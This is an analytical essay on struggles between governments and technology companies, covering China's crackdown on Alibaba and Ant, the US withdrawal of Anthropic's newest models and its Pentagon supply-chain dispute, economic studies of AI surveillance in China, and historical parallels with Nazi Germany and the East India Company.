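A wider crackdown followed. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the internet regulator ordered Chinese app stores to remove its app. Didi later paid a fine of more than $1 billion and left the New York exchange. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, and in January 2023 he gave up control of Ant, cutting his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%.

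Officials signalled an end to the campaign in July 2023, when they fined Ant about $1 billion. In February 2025 Xi Jinping invited Ma and other entrepreneurs to a televised meeting, and a law to promote private business took effect that May. By then Alibaba was one of China's leading AI developers and had promised to spend 380 billion yuan on computing and AI over three years. Ant had still not listed by the end of 2025. The government had become friendlier to companies, but they had gained no new means of resisting it if that changed.

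### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and allied countries' cyber defenders. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so a day later it shut off both models for everyone. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), a summary of an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, describes the order as the first enforcement of export controls against a live AI model.

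The government believed it had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that models already on the market carried the same risks and that one narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the warning came from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which is both a major investor in Anthropic and a developer of AI models.

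On 26 June, Commerce let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos*. It lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and both models were available again on 1 July.

The order's legal basis was weak. Export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, but it is unclear whether letting someone query a model over the internet counts. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether Commerce could have listed the models as controlled goods. The category that would have covered them came from a Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* quotes an expert who objected that export laws "are not a roving license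 to ban unsafe products". Commerce lifted the order before any court could rule on it.

The ban also contradicted a policy only days old. Earlier in June, Trump had signed an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the ban on Fable was mandatory licensing with even less process.

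After June, companies had good reason to treat a voluntary request as an instruction. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model because the government asked it to. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and asks which models it covers, who may read the framework, and whether companies may still share models with other governments. The administration was still keeping the framework private in early November, according to The Information. Under a published licensing law, a company would know what approval required and could sue if it complied and officials still refused, but neither is possible with a secret framework.

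### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By June, Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, on looser terms than commercial customers get. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, which existed only in the contract. Officials did not regard the limits as a danger at the time. They granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

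In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

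Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a *supply chain risk*, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

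The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). Within a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had stopped using Claude.

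Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, justified it in a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in such an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this complaint to reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. The day after Hegseth signed, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

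Hegseth had relied on two statutes that send challenges to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington.

| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Manipulation by "any person", whatever the motive |
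| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated Anthropic's right to due process | Lawful because of the urgency, and any error was harmless |
| Result | Designation struck down; government-wide ban and contractor boycott blocked | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The judges in Washington wrote that they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. But on free speech, the two courts drew different conclusions from the same events about why the government had acted.

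Lin and the Washington majority also emphasised different facts about the technology. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The majority thought this did not settle the matter, because the company shapes each new version through training and the military cannot keep using an old one forever. Government lawyers had made a related argument to Lin in July, that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect like a piece of hardware (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal*). That is a real problem, but it applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other such model.

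Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, reading the 2018 law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case. Henderson objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

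On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's systems, but civilian agencies may use it.

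### A punished critic, a private veto or a missing law

Lin thought the government wanted to make an example of a critic. Hegseth had threatened, in the same meeting, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and to declare it a threat to national security. His subordinate was still trying to sign a contract with the alleged saboteur after the designation. The measures also went far beyond what a dissatisfied customer needs, since banning Claude at the Treasury does not protect a weapons system. In court, government lawyers retreated from Hegseth's announcement. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* lists their assurances, including that contractors could still use Claude on work for other customers.

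The government's supporters see a company trying to dictate terms to an elected government. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may not embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Anyone troubled by Elon Musk's refusal to extend Starlink to Sevastopol has reason to take this argument seriously. No general would want to depend on getting a company's approval in real time, but Michael testified that in one meeting Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to telephone for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits.

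But Musk controlled whether the drones had a connection, whereas Anthropic had only a contract, whose limits the Pentagon had known from the start. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Nobody in the case disputed that the government could stop buying Claude. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, notes that Lin left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier by lawful means. The argument from democratic control justifies ending the contract, and perhaps keeping Claude out of all military systems. It is a much weaker reason for telling defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

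The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that also backed Anthropic in court, thinks neither side should decide how exposed people are to surveillance. *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) applauds Lin's ruling but objects to this being "hashed out and decided in closed-door contract negotiations". EFF blames Congress for failing to pass privacy safeguards.

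The phrase "any lawful use" was worth fighting over because it protects citizens only as well as the law does, and American law has large gaps. Agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. Sifting such data for a whole population used to take more analysts than any agency had, but AI could do it cheaply. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it.

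A statute would bind every supplier, including those that never objected, and would not depend on Amodei's conscience or Hegseth's temperament. But Congress has not passed one, and courts and legislators would struggle to check compliance inside classified systems. Although suppliers are unelected, their refusal is one of the few obstacles left until that changes.

The three accounts are more compatible than their advocates suggest. Retaliation best explains the government-wide ban and the boycott, while worries about dependence explain why the Pentagon wanted different terms. The lack of a law explains why two men were settling the matter in a contract.

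### Who prevails

States won most of these conflicts, but some companies lost much more than others. Ma lost control of Ant. The authorities stopped its listing two days before what was then set to be the largest initial public offering on record, and no independent court reviewed their decision. Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer. It says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But it never signed the clause, and it persuaded one federal judge that the government had broken the law. On 19 November 2026, less than two months after its defeat in Washington, it completed the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press.

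As in Trump's quarrel with Musk over SpaceX's contracts, it mattered whether the government could buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI's agreement, hours after the deadline, confirmed this. Anthropic's new Mythos model was harder to replace. In April 2026, less than two months after Trump's ban, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, was deploying it, and White House officials were discussing collaboration with Amodei. Lin had suspended the ban by then, but her order did not require anyone to seek the company out. If one developer pulled far ahead of its rivals, as in Cotra's scenario, threats to blacklist it would lose most of their force.

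A state's victory over a company does not necessarily reduce the concentration of power, because the power may move from executives to officials. In the United States this can still be an improvement, since voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But voters need to know what the president is doing. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises the June executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. The framework that grew out of the order is secret. In China, the crackdown weakened Alibaba's hold over merchants, which helped its competitors, but it also strengthened officials whom neither merchants nor voters can remove.

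Each time a government wins, other companies also see what happens to those that refuse. Henderson's point about Anthropic's replacement applies to every AI company that wants to sell to the Pentagon. If all of them accept "any lawful use", military AI will be limited only by the law and by the restraint of officials, who write some of the rules.

Owning shares in a company also gives the state a reason to want it to grow. The US government gains as an investor when Intel takes business from other chipmakers, and it decides whether those chipmakers get export licences.

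## What companies and rulers gain from each other

A state and a technology company can depend on each other even if the state owns no shares in the company. The state can offer contracts, data nobody else holds, protection from competitors and foreign regulators, and favourable rules. In return, the company can offer surveillance, computing power, influence over what people read, and the software that runs public services.

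Much of this exchange is routine. According to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*, Britain has signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to improve public services, and its officials sort replies to public consultations with a tool that runs on an OpenAI model. The campaign group worries that governments are turning from regulators into customers and business partners. A department that can't do its work without a company's model has a reason to treat that company leniently.

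Palantir, an American company that sells data-analysis software, got 55% of its revenue from governments in 2024. In April 2025 the US immigration agency, ICE, agreed to pay it about $30 million for a system to track migrants and manage deportations. That August the US Army combined 75 contracts into one agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years.

The value of influence over information is harder to measure. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2026), in *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, reports that Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on Donald Trump's 2024 campaign and used his social network, X, to send a stream of pro-Trump messages to his 200 million followers. Nobody knows how many votes the money or the messages changed.

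### How the exchange becomes a loop

Suppose a protest breaks out in a city whose rulers don't face real elections.

1. The police respond by buying facial-recognition software.
2. The supplier gets money and also video from the city's street cameras.
3. It trains better software on the video, which it sells to shops and foreign governments as well as to the police.
4. The police use the better software to identify protesters, so fewer people dare to protest.
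5. The rulers are now more secure. They have more contracts and data to hand out, and a reason to protect the supplier.

At the next sign of trouble, the police buy again, from a stronger company.

The loop could stall at several points. The software may not stop protests, the company may do so much police work that it neglects its commercial customers, or the rulers may seize the company once it becomes valuable. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, later joined by Andrew Kao, have tested most of the steps on Chinese data.

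### Protests and facial recognition

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. It matches these with police purchases of facial-recognition AI in each prefecture (an administrative area, usually a city and its surroundings) and with the new software that the suppliers registered.

Unrest led the police to buy more surveillance technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely a figure varies, the police signed about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition contracts in the next quarter. The effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38, when the economists counted only unrest they could attribute to the weather. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new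 recruits worked at desks.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases work, because the places with the most unrest buy the most AI. Beraja and colleagues again used the weather, which the police can't control. On a day when people are protesting elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether a protest breaks out in a given city. The economists found that weather favourable to protest led to less of it where the police had more AI, as expected if AI suppresses unrest. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and cameras together cut it by at least half. Neither cameras alone nor AI that belonged to other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made a clear difference. The second result suggests that the effect doesn't simply reflect a competent local government that likes new technology.

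The estimate of a quarter is uncertain. In two of the four versions of the calculation, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. The AI was also not distributed at random, so prefectures that bought a lot of it may differ from others in ways the economists could not see. They checked whether past unrest, officials' career ambitions or police hiring explained the result, and none of them did.

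The suppliers gained too. The economists looked at firms whose first government contract came from the police in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these firms released about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%, and about half of the extra products were for commercial customers. They were also three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms whose first contract came from a different agency in a prefecture with similar unrest, though very few firms in either group exported.

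Police contracts that followed unrest helped a firm's commercial software at least as much as police contracts in calm places did. So repression did not hold the suppliers back, but they might have benefited almost as much from selling to police who had no protesters to identify.

Beraja and colleagues measured the two halves of the loop separately, so they can't show that the extra software went back to the police and made the next protest less likely. They also had to infer the political motive behind a contract from its timing. They say that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI, or its AI industry mainly to repression, and they accept that the fear of seizure could outweigh the benefits to firms. They suggest that a regime that needs AI to stay in power might become more careful with the companies that make it. That is plausible for a supplier of police software, but Jack Ma had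 no such protection, because the state could humble his payments company without risking its hold on power.

### What police data are worth

An earlier paper, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022), isolates what government data contribute. It describes a police department in Heilongjiang province that hired a firm to build a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm with access to such data can train an algorithm to follow one face from camera to camera, then sell a version to a retailer that wants to follow shoppers around a store. In 2019 the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm called government data "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us".

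The economists could not see what data each firm received, so they used the number of police cameras per person as a proxy. They compared 387 firms whose first police contract came from a heavily watched prefecture with 532 whose first came from a lightly watched one. All had won a police contract, so the comparison largely removes the benefits that any such contract brings, such as cash and a good reputation. Three years later, the firms with access to more video had released 1.9 more commercial products than the others, a gain of 20.2% on their output before the contract, and 2.9 more government products, a gain of 51.9%.

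The firms in heavily watched places were already older and richer, but they had not been pulling ahead before they won their contracts, which makes it more likely that the data caused the difference. The data were only part of a contract's value, since firms in the lightly watched prefectures also released almost six more commercial products over the same three years. The study counts products that firms registered with a ministry, which is weak evidence of whether anyone bought them.

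### Selling surveillance abroad

A company that grows through police contracts at home can offer the same tools to other rulers. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals in surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, and the United States came second with 215.

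China's sales lean towards less democratic buyers. It was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a strong democracy, after allowing for the buyer's wealth and for the pattern of China's other high-technology exports. The equivalent figure for the United States was indistinguishable from zero. But the average number of deals per country, among the hundred largest economies, gives a less dramatic picture:

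| Buyers | From all exporters | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 strong democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 weak democracies and autocracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies, which are generally richer, bought more than twice as much surveillance AI as the other countries, but mostly from sources other than China.

Beraja and colleagues also found that autocracies and weak democracies imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, and that elections there tended to become less fair at the same time. Imports had not been rising beforehand, so unrest probably prompted the purchases. It is much less clear that the purchases damaged the elections, since a government that is cracking down may buy cameras and harass the opposition in the same year. The data show only that a deal took place, not how the technology was used, and some of the buyers were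 private companies.

### Newer AI, and democracies

All three studies are about facial recognition and similar tools, and the contracts in the two Chinese studies date from 2013 to 2019. Nobody has published an equivalent measurement for language models, and there is reason to expect a different result. States that film their streets have given facial-recognition firms data they badly need, but language models learn mainly from text, which companies can largely find without a government's help. Bradford points out that censorship in China even restricts the text companies may train their models on.

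Other parts of the exchange may matter more for newer AI. A company that needs vast data centres also needs governments' goodwill, and in return it can offer systems that read files and messages. That is closer to the daily work of a secret police force than matching faces is.

The commercial half of the loop can run in a democracy. Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, the US military research agency whose work led to the internet. It is less clear that the political half can, because a government that loses an election can't use facial recognition to stay in office without also breaking or changing the law.

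The tools can still do harm before that point. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States, live facial-recognition vans in Britain, and a Chinese policing platform called IJOP. In both democracies and autocracies, they found features that make abuse easier, such as police access to data that the state had collected for other purposes, and human reviewers who did not really review anything. Responsibility for some systems was so scattered among agencies and suppliers that nobody could be held to account. The comparison can't show how common these features are, because it covered only six systems, chosen from the kinds of AI most open to abuse. But it does show that a democracy's next government could inherit most of the equipment for repression without anyone having planned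 it.

### From escaping the state to capturing it

In 2021, Ian Bremmer wrote about technology companies as rivals to states. He described Musk, Marc Andreessen and the investor Peter Thiel as "techno-utopians" who, he thought, expected technology to make governments obsolete. Less than four years later, he argued in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that the same men had given up trying to escape the state and were trying to capture it.

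His reasons are that AI and other frontier technologies can't grow without government support, that rivalry with China has made close ties to government more valuable, and that some of these men had turned against democracy. Thiel, for example, has said he does not believe freedom and democracy are compatible.

Bremmer's main evidence is Musk, who by his count spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump. Musk then received sweeping authority to dismiss civil servants and collect government data, while still running his own companies. Bremmer fears a system in which public institutions serve the commercial and political goals of a small technology elite. That is close to fusion, except that the elite has more power than the state. He also says Musk's AI company, xAI, may have been training its models on confidential tax and health records, but he gives no evidence for this.

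Musk's power did not last long, and it depended on Trump's favor, so he had not captured the state. He left the government at the end of May 2025, just after Bremmer's essay appeared, and within a week he and Trump were threatening each other over SpaceX's contracts. Trump also withdrew the nomination of Jared Isaacman, an ally of Musk's, to run NASA. The two men later made up, and Trump nominated Isaacman again in November. The Senate confirmed him in December.

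The wider industry has done better, though not in the Senate, which voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Many AI companies and investors had wanted the ban. In December Trump gave them part of what they wanted with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law, but it suggests that the industry has much more influence over the president than over Congress.

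### Capture, mutual capture or unwillingness

Bradford thinks regulation is weak because governments often don't want to force technology companies to obey, even though they still can. She quotes the political scientist Stephen Walt, who asked whether Facebook or France is more likely to exist in a hundred years. American companies tell lawmakers that they are indispensable in the race against China and that weakening them would endanger the country, and lawmakers believe them.

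Capture and unwillingness can be told apart only when officials and companies fall out. Captured officials would keep serving a company at their own expense, whereas officials who merely found it useful would turn on it when it stopped being useful. Events of the last two years fit Bradford's view better, since Trump turned on Musk, and the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic within days of calling its models exquisite.

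The economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato (2026), in *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, calls the American arrangement "mutual capture". The state needs a handful of firms to keep its lead in technology, and the firms need its subsidies, protection and diplomatic backing. Fortunato and Bradford can both be right if we distinguish the industry from individual companies. The US government could not manage if it lost all of its frontier AI companies, but so far it has been able to punish any one of them because another was ready to take over the work. Individual executives are therefore weaker than Bremmer suggests, but their defeats understate the power of the industry as a whole, which resembles the power Lindblom attributed to business in general in 1977.

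This would change if one company pulled far ahead of the rest. It would also change if models became cheap and widely available. Fortunato argues that the state would then no longer need its private partners and the arrangement would break down. He seems only partly right, because cheap models still need chips and data centres. Bradford reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were expected to spend around $700 billion on AI in 2026. The state might stop depending on the companies that train models and depend more on those that own the computers.

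### Are the American and Chinese systems converging?

Bremmer argues that the Chinese and American systems are converging in practice, because both put power, efficiency and control ahead of consent and accountability. He accepts that the state directs the companies in China, whereas a few companies increasingly direct the state in the United States. Fortunato still sees a contrast because, in his account, China removed the tension between public and private power by abolishing the distinction between them in strategic technology, which the United States has not done.

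The US and Chinese governments' methods have become more alike. The US now uses shareholdings, vetoes and product bans that used to be more typical of China. But American companies can still do things no Chinese company would dare to do. Anthropic defied the Pentagon and took it to court, and rival groups of AI investors campaigned against each other's candidates for Congress.

Bremmer is right about the tools but, for now, wrong about the result. The two countries differ in their courts, their elections and whether the press can report on both sides, and these differences could shrink without any further change in technology.

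### The case for working together

In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and Nicholas Zamiska, one of its senior executives, argue that technology companies should work with the state. Silicon Valley grew out of military research, they write, and its engineers owe a debt to the country that paid for it. Instead, many of the most talented built shopping sites and photo-sharing apps, and some refused to help when the Pentagon asked. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested.

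Karp and Zamiska expect AI weapons to deter wars in this century as nuclear weapons did in the last, and they don't expect America's adversaries to hold back while Americans debate the ethics. They call for a new Manhattan Project to keep the most advanced military AI in the hands of the United States and its allies.

Both men make their living from the cooperation they recommend, but Ukraine is good evidence for their argument. Bradford notes that Microsoft helped defend the country against Russian cyberattacks and that Google built an app to warn civilians of air raids. There is also a democratic argument for cooperation. Engineers who refuse to work for an elected government are themselves exercising power that nobody voted to give them, as Musk did over Crimea.

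The Manhattan Project is an awkward model for Palantir, though. The government owned the factories and the bomb. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and handed it over in 1946. Today's AI companies own what they build and can sell it to anyone the law allows. A government can also use their products against its own residents far more easily than it could use a plutonium plant, and Palantir already supplies both the Army and ICE.

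Cooperation is safest when either side can say no to the other. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army for refusing to consider its software, and won. It has since become one of the Army's most important software suppliers, so a company can evidently sue the military and still do business with it. It is less clear that the Army could now stop using Palantir. Their 2025 agreement does not require the Army to spend the full $10 billion, but every system it moves onto Palantir's software will make leaving more expensive.

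## What history says about big business and dictatorship

Other companies and states found it hard to separate long before Palantir and the US Army did. These earlier cases can help show whether concentrated business power helps dictators rise, and who ends up in charge when a company and a state merge. Nazi Germany is relevant to both questions. The East India Company, which governed much of India, and the American railways of the nineteenth century are relevant mainly to the second.

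### Business and Hitler's rise

For decades after the Second World War, most writers assumed that German industry had paid for Hitler's rise. A memoir published under the name of the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen was titled *I Paid Hitler*, and American judges at Nuremberg had convicted the industrialists Friedrich Flick and Alfried Krupp and several executives of the chemical company IG Farben. Those convictions were mainly for using slave labour and plundering occupied countries, so they are weak evidence about who helped Hitler before 1933.

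The historian Henry Turner rejected the older view in *German Big Business and the Rise of Hitler* (1985). Using company archives and private papers, he found that Thyssen and the coal magnate Emil Kirdorf backed the Nazis, but few of their peers did. Nazi propaganda alarmed big business by attacking capitalism and singling out IG Farben. Large firms that gave money usually gave to several right-wing parties, and an IG Farben executive later called such payments insurance premiums.

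The Nazis raised most of their money themselves. They charged admission to speeches, collected donations in the street and sold brass knuckles and daggers to their stormtroopers. One rally in 1930 cleared 10,000 marks, and the police estimated that an ordinary party could run a campaign on about twice that.

The election results fit Turner's account. The Nazis won 2.6% of the vote in 1928, 18% in 1930 and 37% in July 1932, while unemployment rose to about six million. Donations may have paid for some posters, but the Depression won Hitler far more votes.

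Some historians still disagree. Schönbach (2024), in *Hitler and the German Coal Industrialists*, argues that coal owners in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, played a key part in financing the Nazis, and that Turner missed this partly because some archives were closed to him. Earlier historians had treated the coal owners as minor figures. Schönbach shows that the leading Ruhr companies held half of the 36 seats on the board of the coal owners' association, and that one of these companies made about 40% of Germany's steel. The coal owners' sympathies therefore mattered more than Turner allowed, but their importance in industry doesn't show that their money won elections.

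Hitler became chancellor by presidential appointment, not by winning an election. The Nazis lost 34 seats in November 1932. That month a group of businessmen and landowners petitioned President Hindenburg to make Hitler chancellor, but Hindenburg did not act on the petition. On 4 January 1933 Hitler met Franz von Papen, a former chancellor whom Hindenburg liked, at the house of the banker Kurt von Schröder. Papen then helped persuade Hindenburg, who appointed Hitler on 30 January. The historian Henry Ashby Turner considered Schröder a minor banker who happened to know both men.

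### Who profited

Industrialists who did nothing to make Hitler chancellor could still profit from his rule. In *Betting on Hitler*, Ferguson and Voth (2008) used monthly share prices for 751 firms on the Berlin stock exchange to measure how much investors valued a connection to the Nazis. They counted a firm as connected if anyone on its management or supervisory board had given money to the party, Hitler or the leading Nazi Hermann Göring, or had helped the Nazis politically, for example by signing the petition to Hindenburg. The 115 connected firms, about one in seven, were much larger than the rest and made up more than half of the market's value.

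Between 10 January and 10 March 1933, shares in firms connected to the Nazis rose by about 7%, while other shares barely moved. Ferguson and Voth estimate the advantage at 5% to 8% after allowing for differences such as size and dividends. Connected firms had no significant advantage in the previous two months, when the Nazis seemed to be in decline. Most of the gap opened after 10 February, as the government suspended civil liberties and won a majority with its allies in the election of 5 March. Firms that might supply weapons also did somewhat better, but this did not explain the connected firms' advantage.

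During those weeks, industrialists also funded Hitler's campaign. On 20 February, Göring hosted a group of them at his residence, where Hitler told them that private enterprise and democracy were incompatible. Göring said the coming election would surely be the last for ten years, and probably for a hundred. The meeting led to a campaign fund of three million marks. IG Farben gave 400,000, apparently the largest contribution. Ferguson and Voth attribute 86 million marks of the later rise in its market value to its Nazi connections.

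This is compatible with Turner's argument, because money given on 20 February can't have made Hitler chancellor three weeks earlier, though it did help him consolidate his power. Firms with other links to the Nazis also profited. When Ferguson and Voth reclassified firms whose only link was the February meeting, the estimated advantage fell from 8.4% to 6.5%.

Their definition of a connection is broad. German executives often sat on several boards, so one Nazi supporter could make several companies "connected" even if his colleagues disliked the party. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and Ferguson and Voth leave open how many of the connections eventually proved profitable. But investors had evidently concluded by March 1933 that the regime would favor connected companies. Owners who expect such favor have a reason to accept a dictator they did not choose.

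### Concentration under the dictatorship

In *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020), the legal scholar Daniel Crane agrees with Turner that big business mostly did not support Hitler before 1933. But Crane argues that the extreme concentration of German industry then enabled Hitler to seize and consolidate total power. His evidence includes the files of the American officials who set out to break up German cartels after the war.

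Nazi Germany suggests how concentrated industry could help a dictatorship control an economy. In December 1933, the regime signed a contract with IG Farben, the country's only large producer of synthetic petrol. A government preparing for war could therefore secure much of its future fuel by dealing with one company. A law passed in July 1933 also let the economics minister force firms to join cartels. Owners had built cartels to fix prices and output, and the regime could now use them to pass orders down to thousands of factories. If it had faced hundreds of independent producers, it would have needed more officials, and more owners could have refused.

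Crane points out that most of the conduct that concentrated German industry would be illegal under modern antitrust rules, and he does not conclude that the United States needs much stricter ones. This is less reassuring for AI, because a few firms lead in chips and cloud computing largely through scale and technical skill, which antitrust law allows.

The owners soon found that they had to obey the regime. In 1933 officials threatened the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers with a treason charge until he handed over his patents and a majority of his company. In 1937 the Ruhr steelmakers objected to Göring's plan to smelt low-grade German ore at a loss. Göring set up a state steel company, took some of their ore fields and warned them that he would treat a joint protest as sabotage. Thyssen broke with the regime and fled in 1939, and the state confiscated his property.

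Historians disagree about how far this control reached. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, argue that firms still had ample scope to decide what to produce and where to invest. Even for war-related projects, the state generally offered them a choice of contracts instead of using force. The historian Peter Hayes calls such claims half-truths because they play down how one state intervention led to another.

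Both sides are partly right. Firms could often bargain over contract terms, and most owners kept their property and profits. But the state set the economy's goals, and an owner who challenged them could not expect to keep his company. The regime depended on industry as a whole but could replace any one industrialist, so the relationship was closer to a state commanding its companies than to a merger of equals.

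### The East India Company

The East India Company, which Elizabeth I chartered in 1600 to trade with Asia, took over the government of Bengal. Its army defeated Bengal's ruler at Plassey in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. It kept collecting them through a famine in 1769–70 that killed at least a million people and, by the traditional estimate, ten million.

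Parliament was slow to intervene, partly because many of its members owned the company's stock. It gained leverage in 1772, when the company nearly went bankrupt and asked the government for a loan.

| Year | Law | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | Regulating Act | Created a governor-general and council for Bengal, and made the directors share their correspondence about India with ministers |
| 1784 | Pitt's India Act | Set up a government board that could overrule the directors on civil, military and tax matters |
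| 1813 | Charter Act | Ended the company's monopoly on trade with India, except in tea |
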